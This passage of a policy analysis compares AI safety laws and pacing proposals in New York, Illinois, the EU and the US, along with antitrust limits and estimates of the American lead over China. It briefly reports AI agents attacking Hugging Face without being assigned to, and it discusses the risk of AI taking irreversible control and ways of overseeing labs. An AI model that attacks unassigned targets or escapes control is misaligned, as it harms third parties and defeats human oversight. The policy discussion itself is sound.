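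New York therefore weakened its rule to match California's, even though AI companies couldn't have escaped the stricter version by moving to California. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, wherever its developer is based, just as California's exhaust limits cover any car sold in that state. The act also preserves a company's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, so after a disaster a company could blame a rival's model. But the penalty for breaking its own framework doesn't depend on any harm.

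Illinois then went further than either state by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report. An earlier draft of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have barred auditors from having a financial interest in the company and given them access to unredacted documents.

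An auditor could make a competitor clause harder to abuse. If the clause is in the company's legal framework, the auditor would have to check that the company had met its conditions, including any duty to confirm what the rival was doing. The auditor would have no right to inspect the rival, however, so it would have to rely on the evidence the company had collected. Illinois also lets companies write their own standards, and an auditor can't fault a company for following a weak one.

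### Europe's exemption for theft protection

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their most capable models from theft, but exempts a model if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download.

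This exemption is narrower than the companies' own. The rival's model has to be downloadable, whereas under Google DeepMind's clause it only has to be "publicly available". The company's own model also has to be worse than the open one, so on a literal reading an equally good model doesn't qualify. If the best open models are about six months behind the leading ones, a company could stop protecting a model from theft roughly six months after releasing it.

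The code is much less clear about safeguards against misuse and loss of control. Its commitment on safety measures has no similar exemption, but companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code neither allows nor forbids counting the risk that rivals' models already pose. A company could therefore argue that its release would add little to that risk. The European Commission, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, could reject that argument, but the text doesn't require it to.

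The code does let a company do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, so a careless rival's secret system wouldn't qualify.

### Delays, waivers and preemption

Some governments have cited competitiveness as a reason to postpone or remove AI rules for whole industries. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the act's requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards weren't ready. The proposal was part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive. The final amendment moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring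 and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Nobody had to show that foreign rivals faced lighter rules to justify the delay. The missing standards were a real problem, since a company can't easily prove that it meets requirements nobody has spelled out. The delay also has fixed end dates and needed a vote of the European Parliament, unlike the Commission's postponements of bank capital rules, but another amendment could move the dates.

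In the United States, the competitiveness argument has mainly been used against state laws. In May 2025, the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back against China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation, shortly before New York enacted its law. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the administration's proposal for legislation that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

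A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them, would be broader than any exemption in the earlier cases. It would excuse every AI company from those laws, whether or not it had a foreign competitor, while Florida's growers had to show each year that they had no workable alternative to methyl bromide. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

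In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposes federal preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the one the company proposes. It also wants states to remain free to regulate matters the federal law doesn't cover, such as child safety.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead grant waivers company by company. An AI developer could ask the White House science office to lift or modify a federal rule for two years, and could renew the waiver for up to ten years in total. The developer would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would limit them. Cruz presented the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead of China, but applicants wouldn't need to show that the rule had helped any Chinese company.

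### Proposals to slow the frontier

The proposals of 2026 call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for pacing because AI had sped up its own development since the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had assigned them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown had made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

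The next table shows how far each proposal depends on competitors.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Anthropic, by its own promise | No |
| Common standards and limits for companies in democracies (Amodei, September) | Companies that agree | Yes |
| Co-ordination with China and other authoritarian states (Amodei, September) | Governments that agree | Yes |
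| Federal law on five principles (Amodei, November) | All frontier developers under American law | Not on American rivals; foreign ones are outside it |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework (state legislators, September) | Companies that agree | Yes |
| White House accord (September) | Nobody | No, but it imposes no duty |

Amodei wanted companies to work on voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, because legislation is slow. But he insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

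Amodei's November proposal for a law goes much further than the state laws. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and regulators could block its training, use or release. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds until their safety had improved to match. Amodei proposed no figures for those thresholds.

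Amodei argued that compliance has to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine, because a single company that refused could endanger the public. Under such a law, a company could not excuse itself by claiming that an American competitor was less careful. He nevertheless ruled out a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he too would reject some restrictions because of foreign rivals.

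Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He said that the plan relies on the officials who would enforce it, and that it would let the largest companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. The concern about the largest companies is reasonable, since they would know the most about any proposed standard. However, the law would cover a start-up only when it approached the frontier, and by then it would be spending huge sums on training.

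Nine days before Amodei's September essay, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework together and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). All five had led the work on their states' frontier AI laws, and they thought AI was advancing faster than governments could respond. They did not specify what the companies should do if one of them refused, so a single company could hold up the rest, as a single country could under the 1905 draft of the match treaty.

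The White House accord of 29 September has a different weakness, in that it doesn't commit its signers to the safety measures it lists. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of oversight: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt these measures, and their one firm promise is to meet regularly to set standards. The article, by a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies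 for the government committee that reviews foreign investment, finds nothing in the accord that changes the companies' commercial incentives.

### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that agree to slow development may break the law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development this way. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable, though existing protections for joint research would cover them only in part.

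One of the cases the firm cites, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), is especially discouraging. The engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, and defended the rule with a race-to-the-bottom argument that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and left any exception to Congress.

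AI companies might do better in court than the engineers did, because their agreement would concern the product's danger, not its price. But they have little reason to test this when Congress or the Justice Department could remove the antitrust risk. In a footnote to his September essay, Amodei suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. A law that set the pace of development for every company would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

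Embedded evaluators don't raise this problem because a company can admit them without coordinating with rivals. Commitments that depend on what competitors do, like Anthropic's, are harder to classify. Each company announces its own policy, and courts usually require evidence of an agreement. But a public promise to slow down if rivals do the same looks a little like an offer, and a company whose rivals accepted it might face an antitrust challenge.

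### How much of its lead would America lose?

The main argument for waiting is that a country that slows down alone will lose its lead. That argument depends on how far ahead the country is and whether its rivals would slow down too. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work.

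The first estimate draws mainly on Epoch AI, a research group that found an average gap of about seven months. The second starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. From the past relationship between computing power and capability, the institute inferred that the American laboratories should lead by about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. ChinaTalk's author thinks following saves Chinese companies more time than that, because they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, copy methods that already work and perhaps steal secrets.

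These figures imply that even a large sacrifice of computing power would shorten the lead by less than one might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so if all doublings count equally, each is worth about 3.25 months. An American company that gave up half its computing power would lose about 3.25 months. A safety rule that used up 1 per cent would set the company back about a day and a half. A 90 per cent cut would set it back nearly 11 months, more than the whole present lead. This supports the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* for ordinary safety rules, but not for every kind of slowdown.

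According to ChinaTalk's author, limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would use up part of the lead over Chinese companies, but probably not all of it. Delaying the release of finished models might not reduce the lead at all, the author argues, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from. The author acknowledges that a release delay isn't really pacing, because a lab can keep using the model internally.

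Other estimates are similar. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. That implies Chinese progress would slow to roughly half its present speed. Amodei thinks the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. In *America First*, mtslive expects pacing American laboratories to slow open models from other countries too, but doubts that anyone can measure precisely how much those models depend on American work.

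One objection is that Chinese companies have learned to do more with less computing power. ChinaTalk's author replies that companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find efficient methods at least as quickly. The estimate of how much distillation helps is weaker because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the author suspects the true lead is about two months longer.

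The gap between American and Chinese models also varies by skill. It seems to be smallest in writing software, the skill that matters most for AI that builds its own successors. Chinese models seem to have gained the most from American models in this skill. Anthropic disclosed in February that one Chinese company, MiniMax, had made about 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, mostly to improve its own models' coding.

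American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expected attackers to find ways round them. If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China much. If they fail, the lead stays near six or seven months, but an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. Advocates of pacing can therefore count on a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, but not both.

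The effect of Amodei's waiting period can be estimated in the same way. Suppose a new model would make research *s* times as fast, and the company has to wait *T* days before using it. The company falls behind where it would have been by

delay = *T* × (1 − 1/*s*)

A 90-day wait to use a model that makes research a quarter faster sets the company back 18 days. The setback is 45 days if the model doubles the speed of research and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The delay is therefore small while AI only assists researchers and large once AI does most of the work. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own stricter proposal, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore find such a rule easy to accept. But the delays add up. Waiting for three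 models a year that each doubled the pace would set a company back more than four months a year, enough to use up the present lead over China in about eighteen months if China didn't slow down as well.

### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that governments are sacrificing safety rules for a lead in AI that can't last. As evidence, he cites the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that good regulation can help an industry, as environmental standards helped Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, and that deregulation makes every country less secure because dangerous capabilities spread.

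The opposing view, common in the Trump administration and Congress, is that AI will bring so much military and economic power that the leading country must not risk its lead by following rules its rivals ignore. Amodei accepts part of this view but wants more regulation than most of its supporters.

Abiri's figures and ChinaTalk's support similar policies for nearly opposite reasons. Abiri's suggest that the lead is too fragile to be worth protecting, while ChinaTalk's suggest that it is strong enough to survive a slowdown. If a lead disappears within a year even without regulation, a country that slows down may lose it sooner, which is a difficulty for Abiri's argument. He can reply that the country would be giving up very little. That reply is convincing if AI keeps spreading gradually, because a few months' head start is worth little when everyone soon has the technology.

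The argument for slowing down is less convincing if AI begins to build its own successors. The laboratory that got there first might pull further ahead each month, so the first few months could matter a great deal. But the danger of losing control would also be greatest then. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese spies could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it, because American companies can't yet keep out government hackers. Slowing down while improving security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

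The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would cap the risk that each company could take, initially at the level the United States could achieve without Chinese co-operation. The government would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and could relax it if China sped up, so the rule would work as a competitive-disadvantage exemption for a whole country. In the project's example, a full-speed race carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and the rule would reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead. The 40 per cent figure works out at about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.
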